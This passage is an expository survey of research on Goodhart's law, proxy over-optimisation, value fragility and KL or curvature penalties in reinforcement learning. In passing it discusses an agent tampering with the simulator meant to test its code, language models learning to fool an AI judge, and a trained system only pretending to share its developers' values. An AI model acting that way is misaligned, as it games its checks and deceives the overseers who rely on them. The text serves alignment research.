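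Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors directly. They distinguish four outcomes according to what happens as selection on the measure gets stricter:

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays correlated with the goal among the selected options, and the average goal approaches its maximum. |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum. |
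| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum. |

These definitions differ from those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who call an effect strong when the measure and the goal become negatively correlated. If the goal falls back to its original average, the effect can therefore count as strong under their older definition and weak under the newer one.

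Majka and El-Mhamdi's first result covers goals and errors that are jointly normal. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. If *a* is greater than *b*, the effect is benign. For a high threshold *M*, the average goal among the selected options is about

*M*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, the average goal is about 80% of the threshold. It drops to 71% if *c* is 0.25 and rises to 100% if *c* is −0.25. The condition that *a* exceeds *b* matters because it ensures that *a* + *c* is positive. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the fraction becomes −0.25, so selecting for a higher measure makes the goal worse even though the tails are light.

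Their second result is an example of a strong effect. The goal follows an exponential distribution, whose minimum is zero, while the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. As the threshold *M* rises, the average goal falls in proportion to 1/*M* raised to the power *s* − 1, where a larger *s* means a lighter tail. A threshold ten times as high cuts the average goal to about a hundredth of its value if *s* is 3, and to about a thousandth if *s* is 4. The average falls faster with a lighter tail because of how this example links the error to the goal, so checking the thickness of the tail is not enough.

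The method of selection also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-N sampling avoids the most severe effects for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones. The number of samples limits how extreme the winning score can be. The class excludes power laws, and the result doesn't rule out the milder decline that Huang and colleagues found.

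### Whether an unknown tail calls for a limit

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results to argue that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI systems. They argue that the written objective differs from what developers want, and that the trained model doesn't fully satisfy even the written objective because its capacity, data and training process are limited. Since nobody can write down the true goal, they argue, nobody can measure the tail of the error or find in advance the point where optimisation starts to do harm. They conclude that developers should stop training early or restrict their models' capacity.

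The paper proves no new theorem about tails, and the results it relies on cover only particular distributions. It treats harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default because an error can grow along any of the many dimensions a proxy leaves unconstrained. This is a reason for concern, but uncertainty about how heavy a tail is isn't evidence that it is heavy. Whether a breaking point exists also depends on the tails and on how the error relates to the goal.

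High accuracy in ordinary tests cannot justify unlimited optimisation. When the correlation in those tests is 0.99, selecting the best option in billions may be safe, or selecting just the top tenth may already do harm. Maier and colleagues give no method for deciding where to stop, and stopping too early gives up further gains if the error turns out to be harmless.

### How much information a safe proxy must carry

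The tail results apply to a given proxy. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent for the proxy to be safe. In their model, the environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy, and every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns about the environment. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

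Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the value of the best policy anyone could choose without knowing the environment or the true rewards. A robot with random settings, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the value of competently maximising a reward unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot that did this might rearrange the world completely. They assume that the second baseline is much lower than the first, and call an expected result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

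Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

information ≥ *D*/*p*.

Here *p* is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of maximising an unrelated reward. *D* grows without limit as that value and its variability approach zero.

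The division by *p* arises because the designer must plan without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose every outcome has a random label from 1 to 1,000, and only outcomes with one of these labels will be attainable. The agent will choose the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest, so a reliable proxy must rank a safe outcome highest within most labels. If the rewards of different outcomes are independent, information about outcomes with one label does not help predict the rewards of outcomes with another. The designer therefore has to supply information separately for each label, which takes about 1,000 times as much information as one label would.

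The minimum depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the value of maximising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation, is 0.01, so that *D* is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be reached with probability above one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits, which is only about 290 kilobytes.

Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. For *D* to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the chance that a random outcome is safe would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Safe outcomes may well be that rare among all possible strings of characters, since almost every random string is gibberish,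 but a designer could exclude gibberish with a short rule. The theorem does not allow for such rules, because it assumes that the reward of each outcome is independent of all the others. It also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good.

A second theorem relaxes the independence of rewards. Outcomes fall into known groups, and rewards are identical within a group but independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. If some group is attainable half the time, the minimum may be only a few bits. Marklund and colleagues expect grouping to help much less, because similar outcomes are often attainable in the same circumstances. If a policy always leads to a single outcome, and all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all, the group is no more attainable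 than any of its members.

Their third theorem is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy with no more than that many bits improves on the harmless baseline if the agent optimises it weakly enough. The only condition is that some of the policies tied for best in advance sometimes turn out better than others. The agent in this theorem pays a penalty for moving away from those policies. (The later section on adding curvature discusses such penalties.)

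The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and a suitable degree of optimisation exist, but not how to find them or how large the gain would be. All three theorems also assume the designer fixes the proxy once, so they do not cover an agent that keeps learning what people want.

### Related and unrelated outcomes

Under a smooth concave objective, a few observations say a lot about choices that nobody has tried. Take the square-root version of the two-good example, and suppose someone knows only that the objective is concave along the budget line and has measured its value at three splits:

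| Split (*x*/*y*) | True value |
|---|---|
| 40/60 | 7.049 |
| 50/50 | 7.071 |
| 60/40 | 7.021 |

A concave curve lies below the extension of any straight line between two of its points. Extending the line from 60/40 through 50/50 to 40/60 gives 7.121, and no untried split can be worth more than that. An agent that stops at 50/50 therefore loses at most 0.7%, wherever the best split is. If the values of the splits were independent, as in Marklund and colleagues' main theorem, the agent could learn nothing about any other split from the same three measurements.

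Knowing that the objective is concave is more useful than knowing that nearby outcomes have similar values. With 100 goods, just classifying each amount as high or low produces 2^100 groups of similar outcomes. If the groups' values were unrelated, there would be too many to check. Concavity avoids this problem because it also relates the values of outcomes that are far apart.

Budgets, diets and staff time often fit the concave model over a moderate range. Moving an hour of staff time from one task to another usually changes the result a little, and each further hour tends to do less good. Software often does not fit the model, because two almost identical versions of a program can have very different consequences. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent that manages an energy grid also modifies the simulator meant to test its code. The change might be only a few lines, but it removes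 the protection that the test provided.

Even so, a person who objects to an agent tampering with one test will usually object to it tampering with the next, so an agent can learn about a huge number of outcomes from a single correction. Real cases therefore tend to be more regular than Marklund and colleagues' model and less smooth than a concave objective. The loss formulas are most reliable where small changes in the choice change the result only slightly. Thresholds, safety switches and access to the evaluation need separate checks.

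### Recognising an extreme optimum

An optimum that puts most goods at zero is worth checking, although it may be correct, for example if the true objective is linear. Counting the goods above zero can miss a problem, so it is better to look at the largest shares as well. With a weight of 1,000 on the worthless use, maximizing the logarithmic proxy still puts some money into all 100 uses, but 91% of the budget goes to the worthless one.

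Another sign is an amount in the proposed choice that falls below the lowest or above the highest amount in the data. A choice can still be unusual if each amount is within its observed range but the combination has never been seen. Comparing the proxy's score with earlier scores also helps, because a score far above all of them may come from a large error.

A third sign is that each correction leads to a new oddity. When George Dantzig ruled out vinegar, for example, the computer's next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. This pattern suggests that the objective or its data are unreliable over a whole region and that the optimiser moves to the next worst error after each correction, so one more correction is unlikely to be enough.

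When a choice can be made gradually, a small step towards the proposed optimum is a useful test of the objective. Take the version of the 100-use example where units after the first add no value on the last use, and suppose the agent starts with one unit on each use and moves 10 units to the last one. The linear proxy predicts that total value will rise from 100.02 to 100.22, but it actually falls to 90.02. Measuring the result after this first step would reveal the error while 90% of the value remained. The test works only if people can measure the result without relying on the proxy, and only if the first step can be reversed or does little harm.

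## Judging the claim that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky gives other examples besides the mind without boredom to show that losing a single dimension of value can ruin the future. One mind values the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible.

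Yudkowsky's boredom example rests on his argument that most maximisers would explore only as long as exploring was useful, and would then spend most of their time repeating the best option they had found. An agent with a linear objective does the same when it puts its whole budget into one use.

All these examples remove something completely. Yudkowsky has also made a stronger claim, quoted by Carlsmith, that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value an AI created from it would fall rapidly. The examples do not establish this, because a mutation may change a value slightly without deleting it.

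### Fragility between any two agents

Carlsmith points out that the argument from extremal Goodhart isn't limited to AI. It applies to any two agents whose values differ slightly, and implies that a future optimised intensely for one agent's values will be worth little by the other's.

If that is true, people should worry about each other too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily accept a life of simulated experiences, which Yudkowsky counts as a disaster. Two groups of utilitarians who both want to maximize pleasure, but disagree slightly about which kind is best, might each fill the universe with something the other considers worthless. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people can't trust even their own later selves, whose values may have shifted a little. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion and thinks many people with that much power would do much better than the argument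 predicts. If small differences in values between people are tolerable, that is some evidence that small differences between people and AI systems may be too.

Whether value is fragile is a separate question from whether people would agree after careful reflection. Two people who start with different views about animals might come to share almost the same values after years of thought, yet the small remaining difference could still be disastrous under intense optimisation. Or they might never agree, and each might still be happy with a future the other had designed.

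Some values are clearly not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be content in a universe that a paperclip maximiser had filled with paperclips. The maximiser would consider a universe with one paperclip nearly worthless, so fragility can hold in one direction and not the other. Goals that need few resources are generally easier to satisfy in someone else's future. A person who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not object much to a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer.

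Besides a small difference in values, the formal argument requires that the options with the highest proxy scores be, on average, no better than options picked at random. Whether this is true depends on how heavy-tailed the errors are and how they relate to true value (see the previous section).

### Faces without noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value doesn't survive having one of its components set to zero. Grace compares values to faces. A face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, but image models trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get many things slightly wrong than to leave one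 out.

Grace also argues that human values cover a region rather than a single point. People would probably still differ after reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell within this region would be no worse, in expectation, than some other human in charge of the future. The question is therefore how close an AI's values have to be to human values, and Grace says nobody knows. Grace can't think of a concrete utility function that is close enough to a human one for training to produce it but disastrous to maximise.

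The comparison with faces works better for learning than for optimising. An image generator draws typical faces, whereas a maximiser does something more like searching all possible images for the one a face detector scores highest. Such searches tend to produce strange images that no person would take for a face, and this can happen even when the detector is accurate on ordinary photographs. An agent that used its learned values more like an image generator, by choosing among fairly ordinary plans, would fit Grace's comparison better but would also miss plans that were both unusual and very good.

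Grace accepts that training might produce a system that only pretends to share its developers' values. Its real values could then be arbitrarily far from theirs, however accurate it was on the training examples.

Much of this disagreement disappears if we take fragility to mean how much the value of the outcome changes when an agent's goals change. This sensitivity depends on which part of the goals changes, how large the change is, how hard the agent optimises, and whether people can correct the agent before the damage becomes permanent.

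The size of a change depends on how we measure it. Altering one character could turn a weight of 0.49 into 0.48 or 9.49. One wrong byte in Yudkowsky's 1,000-byte specification is a tiny error if we count bytes, but it could reverse the sign of a weight. To predict the loss, we need to measure the error in marginal values, including at the choice the agent ends up making.

### How much boredom is enough

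Boredom is a form of diminishing returns, because each repetition of an experience is worth less than the one before. A mind without boredom therefore has a linear proxy for a strictly concave objective, and we can calculate how the outcome changes as boredom weakens.

Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide among 100 equally good kinds of experience. The true value of each kind is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the best plan is one hour of each. The agent overrates one kind by 2% and raises the hours to the power *r* instead of 1/2. A higher *r* means weaker boredom, and at *r* = 1 there is no boredom.

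| Agent's exponent *r* | Hours on the overrated kind | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 1.04 | 0.0002% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.005% |
| 0.99 | 6.8 | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | almost 100 | 90% |
| 1 (no boredom) | 100 | 90% |

The agent's boredom can be much too weak without doing much harm. Under the true objective, doubling the time on an experience cuts the value of another moment of it by 29%. At *r* = 0.9 the cut is only 7%, but the agent still spreads its time almost evenly. Most of the value disappears only when the agent has almost no boredom.

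How much value is lost depends on how many kinds of experience a good future needs. An agent that spends all its time on one of *N* equally good kinds gets 1/√*N* of the attainable value, which is 10% for 100 kinds and 0.1% for a million. If a good future needs a million kinds, Yudkowsky's description of an almost worthless future is accurate for a mind that never gets bored.

Yudkowsky's other examples depend on values that multiply rather than add. If experiences are worthless unless someone is conscious of them, no amount of anything else can make up for a lack of consciousness. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, each proportional to the resources devoted to it, so that the best plan is an even split. An agent that devotes 10% too much to two factors and 10% too little to two others loses only 2% of the value, but an agent that devotes nothing to one factor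 loses all of it.

The fragility claim therefore holds in a limited form. A proxy can lose most of the value if it omits an important good, treats a curved objective as linear, or badly misjudges even one use of resources. Slightly wrong weights on the right goods do not lose most of the value, because the limits on loss calculated earlier apply to both curved and linear objectives.

So whether value is fragile in practice depends on which of these errors training produces. Grace's comparison suggests that learning from data makes complete omissions less likely. But omissions still happen when a list of criteria determines the reward, as with the medical rubrics described earlier.

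### An AI that gives human values 1% of its weight

An AI can have mostly non-human goals and still care a little about what people value. How much it leaves for people depends on the curvature of its objective. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) write that civilisation could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, which indicates the scale of the resources at stake.

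Suppose an AI controls all of them, and its objective gives a weight of 0.99 to resources spent on its own goal and 0.01 to resources spent on human values. If the objective is linear, every galaxy is worth more to the AI when it serves the AI's own goal, so people get nothing. If it uses square roots, the two amounts are in the ratio of the squared weights:

0.01²/0.99² = 1/9,801.

Human values then get one part in 9,802, or about 0.01%. If the objective uses logarithms, the AI divides the resources in proportion to the weights, so human values get 1%.

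These shares are small, but 0.01% of 20 billion galaxies is about two million galaxies. How good that is depends on the shape of human values, which can differ from the shape of the AI's objective. As a bounded example, suppose the value of *n* galaxies is *n*/(*n* + 1). One galaxy then gives half the maximum value, and nine give 90%. The next table shows the results as percentages of the value of all 20 billion galaxies to people.

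| AI's objective | Galaxies for human values | Linear human values | Square-root human values | Bounded human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square-root | 2 million | 0.01% | 1% | over 99.9999% |
| Logarithmic | 200 million | 1% | 10% | over 99.9999% |

With bounded human values, the results in the table are almost all or nothing. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses a similar idea called Dichotomy, which holds that the future is almost certain to be worth either close to zero or some specific very high amount. The article considers three arguments for Dichotomy, one of which is that value has an upper limit. With linear or square-root human values, the difference between two million and 200 million galaxies matters a great deal.

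If the AI's objective is only slightly curved, people get very little. If it raises each amount to the power 0.9, about one part in 10^20 of the resources goes to human values. The reachable galaxies contain about 10^22 stars, so this share is about 110 stars, which could still be plenty if satisfying human values takes only a few star systems. With an exponent of 0.99, the share is about one part in 10^200, which is far less than an atom. The exponent has to be below about 0.91 for people to get even one star.

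The calculation assumes that the AI's 1% goes to what people actually value, not to a distorted version of it. It also assumes that the AI applies the curve to each goal separately, because taking the logarithm of the whole weighted sum would again leave people with nothing. Finally, it assumes that what the AI does with the other 99% or more isn't bad by human standards. The last assumption matters especially under some bounded views, as the next calculations show.

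### Why most futures might still fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1, where a best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has a value of 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. They call any future with a value above 0.5 mostly great.

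A moral view is "fussy" if it makes mostly-great futures very unlikely, for example less than 1% likely. This probability assumes that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. A view that makes mostly-great futures likely is "easygoing".

The main test case is a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people live freely at any one time, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. It sounds close to ideal, but on several moral views it has a serious flaw, which need not make anyone there unhappy. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation confined to one solar system loses almost all the value it could have had. People there might also treat digital minds as property, or promote pleasure when achievement and friendship mattered more.

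Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is a product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is about 0.03. One low factor can make the product small even when the others are high. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02.

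The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If all five always had the same score, because the same wisdom or carelessness affected them all, the average product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, even though each factor was no better on average. The model also draws the factors at random, whereas an agent that maximised the product with slightly wrong weights would keep all five high. The model therefore shows how rarely good futures arise by chance, but provides little evidence about what a nearly correct objective would produce.

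### Linear views

On a linear view, each additional galaxy of flourishing adds as much value as the first. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, assuming the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to extremely good use.

In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that civilisation would have to use these resources in nearly the best way. They expect the best uses to produce far more value per unit of resources than almost any other, just as a few cities are far larger than the rest. Part of their evidence is a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's memories of a few experiences are weak evidence about what future minds could feel, but Moorhouse and MacAskill also rely on general arguments, such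 as one based on the huge number of possible ways to use resources.

If the best use of resources is worth far more than the rest, a future that uses resources carelessly will lose most of its potential value. But this gap also protects against small errors in the weights. Suppose the best use of a galaxy is worth 100 and the next best 50. An agent that underrates the best use by 10% and overrates the next by 10% still compares 90 with 55 and chooses correctly. The agent goes badly wrong if it never considers the best use, or if it greatly overrates a poor one.

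A target can therefore be narrow without being fragile. An archer whose aim is slightly off may often hit a small target that a random arrow would rarely hit. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that nobody makes a special effort to reach the best futures, which leaves open whether a society that deliberately aimed at them would succeed.

### Bounded views that behave like linear ones

Whether an upper limit on value would make a very good future easier to reach depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, it may not help, because a huge amount of value may already exist in places that people can never affect. Human civilisation would then add only a tiny amount to the total, and over such a short range the curve is almost straight.

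A square-root function isn't bounded, but it shows the same effect. Suppose value is the square root of all the good in the universe, and people can add up to one unit. If nothing else exists, adding half a unit gives 71% of the gain from adding a whole one. If a million units already exist elsewhere, it gives 50.000006%. In the second case, value is practically linear in what people add, so they would again need almost all the resources they could reach.

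The same problem can eliminate the share the AI gives to human values in the 1% example. Suppose the AI values each goal by the square root of all the resources serving it anywhere in the universe, and distant civilisations already devote equal amounts to the two goals. The AI then leaves nothing for human values here unless it controls more than 9,800 times the resources already serving each goal elsewhere. Below that level, so many resources already serve human values that the AI gains more by devoting all of its own to the other goal.

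To avoid this, a bounded view has to apply the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have a serious flaw because they can violate stochastic dominance, which means they can prefer one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

### One part in 10^22

Even when the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, the result depends on whether the view applies the curve to goods and bads separately and then adds the two values, or subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the curve once.

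Suppose *n* star systems' worth of goods have a value of *n*/(*n* + 1), so a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5. Suppose also that bads are counted separately, and that *n* star systems' worth of them have a value of −*n*/(*n* + 1). Now imagine a civilisation that spans all 10^22 reachable stars and is wonderful everywhere except for one star system's worth of bads.

| Star systems' worth of bads | Value with separate counting | Value with joint counting |
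|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Under separate counting, bads amounting to one part in 10^22 are enough to bring this future down to the threshold for being mostly great, and one part in 10^21 removes over 90% of its value. The value of the goods is already close to its upper limit, so adding more goods can't compensate, while the first few bads still have nearly their full effect. If bads count for more than goods, or if there is no limit on how bad things can get, an even smaller amount would be enough.

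Separate counting changes how we should read the 1% example. Two million galaxies may bring the goods almost to their maximum, but the AI uses nearly 20 billion for something else. A paperclip factory with no conscious beings in it would add no suffering. If the AI's work involved even a few star systems' worth of suffering, counting it separately could cancel almost all the value.

Joint counting avoids the problem, because subtracting one star system from 10^22 makes no practical difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such a view is probably easygoing if its limit is low enough and applies to humanity's contribution. They consider it a narrow exception and object to it on three grounds, including that it violates stochastic dominance.

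Their second objection is that tiny changes can have enormous effects. Suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel out some number of galaxies of goods, so that the future is only as good as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star would then make the future mostly great, even though the balance between good and bad had hardly changed.

They also point out that the view may favour extinction if there is no limit on how bad the future can be. In one of their illustrations, the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000 and the best has a value of 1. A gamble with a chance of just over one in 10,000 of the worst future would then be worse than extinction, even if it otherwise guaranteed the best future.

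### Replies to the argument

The case against separate counting is that its results depend on what counts as a single good or bad. A happy life may include some terrible afternoons. If the unit is a moment, those afternoons are bads, and a civilisation of happy people contains an enormous number of them, but if the unit is a whole life, the same civilisation may contain none. The figure of one part in 10^22 therefore doesn't mean much until separate counting has a defensible unit, and people who reject separate counting for this reason have one less argument against easygoing views.

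Another reply is to change how joint counting works. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a concave function of the number of people. This answers the objection about tiny changes, because one more happy star system hardly affects the average or the number, so it can't turn a future worth nothing into a mostly-great one. But the view still has to be applied only to the difference humanity makes, because otherwise it is nearly linear in practice. It may also still imply that extinction is better if there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

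A small fraction of the best feasible value can still be a large amount in absolute terms. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, one contributor warns against picturing a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or neutral. Today's world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, yet it would be very different from Yudkowsky's futures of paperclips or endlessly repeated experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill could therefore be right about how much value a future would miss, but their argument would not show that the future would be worthless.

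Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is unsure which moral view is correct and divides their confidence equally among three, one unbounded and two bounded above. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, for an average of 0.53, which would make it mostly great. By the same method, the two million galaxies in the 1% example would be worth about two-thirds of the best feasible future, as long as the AI did nothing bad with the rest.

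This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because it makes the weight of each view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the unbounded view's weight in choices of a known size by a factor of more than a billion. The methods they find more plausible give the unbounded view more weight in choices among futures better than extinction, which would bring the value of the two million galaxies closer to 0.01%.

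## Adding curvature to an objective on purpose

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to get more of it. The usual aim is to maximise expected reward, which is linear in the quantities the agent controls, so the optimum tends to be at a corner. Developers can add curvature to prevent this, but doing so lowers performance if the original reward was correct.

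### Why trained agents end up at corners

In the standard model, an agent moves among finitely many states and has finitely many actions in each. Its policy determines how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The attainable frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided set whose vertices correspond to policies that never randomise. With one state and two actions, the problem is the same as the linear two-good example.

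*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this geometry to explain why training on a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Suppose a robot visits two rooms equally often and can press a button in each. It presses the button on a share *u* of its visits to the first and a share *v* of its visits to the second. The true reward is *u* − 0.2*v*, but the proxy is *u* + 0.2*v*.

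The robot starts with both shares at 0.5, which gives a true reward of 0.4. Training moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so *u* rises five times as fast as *v*. When *u* reaches its limit of 1, *v* is 0.6 and the true reward is 0.88. After that only *v* can rise, so the robot moves along the edge of the polytope until *v* is also 1, and the true reward falls to 0.8.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two reward functions as an angle, which is about 23 degrees here. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward were below about 11 degrees, the proxy's weight on *v* would be negative. The robot would then finish at the best vertex, where *v* is 0, and the true reward would never fall. The final policy switches abruptly from one vertex to the other as the angle passes that threshold.

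To measure how common such falls are, they generated grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward and blended the two to make proxies at different distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a fall in true reward after an initial rise. That share depends on how they drew the environments and rewards, so it does not estimate how often real training goes wrong.

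They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below the sine of that bound times the length of the proxy's reward vector. For the robot, this threshold is 0.39. The proxy reward rises by 1.02 per unit on the first stretch and only 0.2 on the second, so training stops at the turn, where the true reward is 0.88. If the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.18 and training would continue to the wrong vertex.

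With a correct limit on the angle, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments. It also gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward function within the angle could start to fall.

Researchers have since looked for methods that work on systems too large for anyone to compute the whole polytope. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst-case reward and uses a second trained model to estimate the frequencies. Optimising for the worst case adds curvature because the minimum of several linear functions is concave. Suppose the weights in the two-good example are either 0.49 and 0.51 or the reverse. An agent that maximises the lower of the two possible values splits its 100 units evenly and gets 50 either way, whereas putting all 100 into one good would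 give it either 51 or 49.

Training can also drift to a corner when several outcomes are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, model training's push on an outcome as its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose two equally good answers have an advantage of 0.5 each and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The pushes are 0.15 and 0.10, so the more common answer gains more probability, and its push then grows further. A linear objective doesn't stop this, because every mixture of equally good answers has the same value.

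One remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 would give a 51/49 split. A logarithmic objective gives the same split, so the remedy amounts to replacing a linear objective with a strictly concave one.

### Entropy and KL penalties

A more common approach is to keep the reward and subtract a penalty for extreme policies. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for spreading its probabilities *pᵢ* more evenly, as measured by the entropy −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy with probabilities *qᵢ*, as measured by the KL divergence Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*). For a language model, the reference is usually the model before this stage of training.

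*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that subtracting the KL divergence from a reference policy is the same as adding the entropy and a term that is linear in the probabilities. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the special case where the reference gives every action the same probability, so the linear term is constant and only the entropy matters. Entropy is strictly concave, and adding a linear term doesn't change its curvature. The penalised objective therefore has a single best policy, which gives every action some probability as long as the reference does.

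The penalty has a strength, *β*, that multiplies the KL divergence. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the ratio between the probabilities of any two options at the optimum:

*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*q*₁/*q*₂) × exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*β*),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their rewards under the proxy. Suppose the proxy gives two options rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 and the reference treats them equally. The gap is 0.02, so a strength of 0.1 makes the ratio exp(0.2), or about 1.22, and the split is 55/45. The next table adds what the agent loses, as a percentage of the best attainable reward, if the proxy is right and if it has swapped the two rewards.

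| Penalty strength *β* | Split | Loss if the proxy is right | Loss if the rewards are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55/45 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.02 | 73/27 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.001 | practically 100/0 | practically none | 3.9% |

The choice now changes gradually with the weights. Swapping the rewards moves ten percentage points of probability at a penalty strength of 0.1, compared with all of it without a penalty. The earlier bound on movement also applies, because the marginal value of probability falls at a rate of *β*/*p*, which is at least *β*.

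However, the two losses in each row add up to 3.9%. The true objective is still linear, so adding curvature only moves loss from one case to the other. If the proxy is right more often than not, the penalty lowers the worst loss but raises the average one. For a near-tie between two options, the penalty lowers the average loss only if the true objective is itself curved or the proxy is usually wrong.

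### What a penalty costs when the proxy was right

The added curvature does more harm when the best option is rare under the reference model. Suppose the right answer to a question scores 1, every other answer scores 0, and the reference model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. With a strength of 0.1, the trained model gives the right answer 96% of the time, but with a strength of 0.2 it does so only 13% of the time, even though the proxy is perfect.

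The same arithmetic protects against rare mistakes. Suppose instead that the proxy scores one worthless answer a point above all the others, and that the reference gives this answer once in a million attempts. The trained model gives it about 2% of the time with a penalty strength of 0.1, and 99.8% of the time with a strength of 0.05. Doubling the error to two points while keeping the strength at 0.1 has the same effect, so a penalty that limits one error can fail almost completely against another twice as large.

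In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) measured both the cost and the benefit on school mathematics problems. They trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one set of runs, a fixed rule checked the final answer and its format. In the other, a language model judged the answer, and the model in training could learn to fool it. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

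| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

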